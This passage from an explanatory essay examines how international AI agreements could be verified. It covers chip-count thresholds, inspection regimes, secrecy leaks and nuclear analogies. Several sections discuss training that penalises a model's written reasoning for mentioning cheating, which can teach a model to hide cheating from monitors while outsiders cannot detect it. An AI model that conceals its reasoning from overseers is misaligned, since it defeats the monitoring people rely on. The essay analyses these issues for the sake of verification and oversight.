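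Scope and timing also limit what a rival could conclude. METR's autumn publications covered the pace of research, the quality of Anthropic's risk reports and the monitoring of AI agents, and none of them certifies that a developer left its model's reasoning alone during training. Amodei's proposal would include training pipelines, but the evaluators would have to examine them while training is under way. The acceleration study appeared twelve weeks after the work began, long enough for a developer to finish a stage of training and release the model.

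### Counting computation

Proposals for verifying AI agreements mostly start with chips, because chips are the part outsiders can count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

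Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 16 chips would take about a week to reach 10²² operations, the threshold for needing approval, and about two years to reach 10²⁴, the threshold for prohibition. The owner of a small unmonitored cluster could therefore train a model without the required approval fairly easily, but would struggle to train one of the prohibited size.

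The coalition would locate existing chips through supply-chain records, mandatory reports, power consumption and surprise inspections. It would track new chips from the few factories that can make them. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips could distinguish training from ordinary use, which would allow fewer inspections and more freedom for harmless work.

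Daley considers a weaker bargain, meant to prevent surprise, in which the two countries would have to declare any training run above a set size in advance but could still carry it out. Cloud companies and laboratories would keep tamper-evident records, which a joint technical body would compare with chip inventories. He expects this bargain to appeal only if neither side believes a small lead could become permanent, because otherwise the leader would have no reason to give warning.

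None of these systems would reveal what a model had been rewarded for. Two developers could train the same model on the same chips for the same number of days, with one grading only the final answer and the other also grading the reasoning and deducting marks for any mention of cheating. The penalty would change a number fed back to the model but add almost no arithmetic, so the two companies' chip logs and electricity bills would be nearly identical. Even a small breach could matter. The faulty samples in Opus 4.6's training, fewer than one in 10,000, came near the end, and Redwood Research thinks it plausible that they still affected the model's behaviour.

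Scher and colleagues accept that chip counts do not cover everything. Their proposed agreement would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, and for this they rely on interviews and whistleblowers. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI, summarises a similar proposal whose measures beyond hardware include placing auditors inside companies, building automated auditors and using espionage.

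Hardware might still help if chips could record which program they ran as well as how much work they did. An inspector could then apply Redwood Research's test to the program, changing the reasoning and checking whether the reward changes, and the chip's record would show that the company had used that program in training. Without the record, a dishonest company could hand over a clean program and train with another. The test would miss indirect pressure, such as when rewarding good-looking answers also changes the reasoning behind them. To detect that, an inspector would need to measure how training affects a model's traits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for describing the training pressures that make a trait more common. Applying it to a real case would require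 the developer's training data.

### When inspection exposes secrets

Coe and Vaynman argue that proving compliance can expose a state to its rival. Developers might refuse such an inspection for the same reason, even if they intended to comply. If the inspecting state needs more openness than the inspected state can tolerate, no agreement is possible, even when both sides would prefer mutual restraint to an arms race.

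In the repeated game with its original payoffs and a patient party, deterrence required an 11% chance of detection per period. Suppose inspection leaks secrets that lower each party's payoff by 1 per period while the agreement lasts. That halves the gain from joint restraint over a race and raises the required chance of detection to 22%. With a loss of 1.5 the required chance is 44%, and with a loss of 2 no inspection could sustain the agreement, because restraint would be worth no more than a race. Closer inspection that leaks more secrets therefore raises both the chance of catching a cheat and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating.

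Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe identify two features that make a technology hard to control. The first is poor distinguishability, meaning that outsiders cannot easily tell forbidden uses from permitted ones. The second is close integration with ordinary industry and military work, so that an inspection exposes much else. To illustrate these features, Daley contrasts missiles in silos with biotechnology. The missiles are large, stay in place and resemble nothing else. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may contain valuable processes unrelated to weapons.

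Daley places computing clusters between these cases, since a cluster is easy to find but may serve science, business and the military at once. Training practices are harder to control because they are both harder to find and harder to tell apart. A permitted reward and a forbidden one can differ by a few lines of code, and that code is among the things a developer most wants to hide. Anthropic lists training information among the commercially sensitive material it cannot publish.

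In Daley's account, these problems reinforce each other. A laboratory that fears spying restricts the data it hands over, the gaps leave doubt about compliance, and domestic opponents cite this doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better analysis helps inspectors catch cheating but also lets them infer more from harmless records. For example, a series of reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could store the records and analyse them later with stronger AI.

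He asks for what he calls filterability, which means that an inspection system should show only whether a party is complying, and that the inspected party should be able to check what the inspectors collected and kept. Arms control has one good example. According to Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, a 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Redwood Research's test might work similarly, since it would show only whether the reasoning changes the reward.

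Daley thinks no one yet knows whether inspectors could achieve this for large-scale computing against a determined state. He recommends that the parties test proposed systems together before their negotiating positions harden, using agreed assumptions about how someone might cheat. He notes that seismologists spent two decades on such tests before the nuclear test ban of 1996, longer than AI negotiators can wait. Inspections also need to be fast, because a system that discovers a forbidden run after the developer has copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

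His argument draws on arms-control history, and nobody has run an AI inspection regime that could confirm it. METR's experience at Anthropic fits the first step, because fear of helping competitors led to redactions that weakened the published case. It does not yet show the rest of the cycle, since Anthropic gave METR more access over time. A trusted intermediary that does not compete with the company can also avoid some of the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe between rival states.

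### Where the nuclear comparison misleads

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison say that AI is a general-purpose technology while a nuclear weapon is a narrow one, that software is hard to detect, that private companies lead AI development, that experts disagree about the danger, and that the technology changes quickly. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful without a close match, since it can also show which nuclear policies would fail for AI. She also reports an argument that the major nuclear powers agreed to stop the spread of weapons only once each was vulnerable to the others, and that no such shared understanding exists yet for AI.

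Fujimoto and Benz use nuclear arms control as their template but see a gap in verification. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, whereas methods for looking inside an AI model do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. They also cite Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's view that AI advances in "small laboratories and computing clusters". That description fits training practices well, but not the largest training runs, which need more power than many factories.

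The Google and Anthropic accidents show that a developer can break a rule about training and not find out until several models later. A government knows when it has exploded a nuclear weapon, and this difference matters for any trigger.

The table sets these AI cases beside the earlier ones. A gain counts as lasting if the cheat keeps it after discovery.

| Forbidden act | Visible sign | Detection threshold | Delay before discovery | Lasting gain |
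|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship over 35,000 tons, 1930s | Hull in the shipyard | Several thousand tons of excess weight could escape notice | Months for rumours, years for the true size | Yes, the ship, though rivals could build their own in about three years |
| Nuclear test in the air, 1958–61 | Debris and sound waves | About 10 kilotons for near-certain detection | Usually days | Yes, test data |
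| Nuclear test underground | Earth tremor | 20 kilotons for the network planned in 1958, about half a kiloton now, higher in a cavity | Minutes for the tremor; over five years before the public accusation about China in 2020 | Yes, test data, but small tests teach less |
| Deferred DNA experiment, 1974–75 | None until a colleague talked or a paper appeared | No instrument could detect it | Unknown; over eight months for a 1977 breach of the later rules | Some, such as a head start on the next experiment |
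| AI training run above a size limit | Chips, buildings and power use | 10²² to 10²⁴ operations in the 2025 proposal | Possibly weeks with monitoring, or until release without it | Yes, the trained model |
| Penalising a model's written reasoning | Perhaps cleaner reasoning, which looks like an improvement | None known from outside; about 0.6% of samples for an insider who checks 100 | Until someone inside finds and discloses it | Yes, the trained model, though it may be less safe for its owner too |
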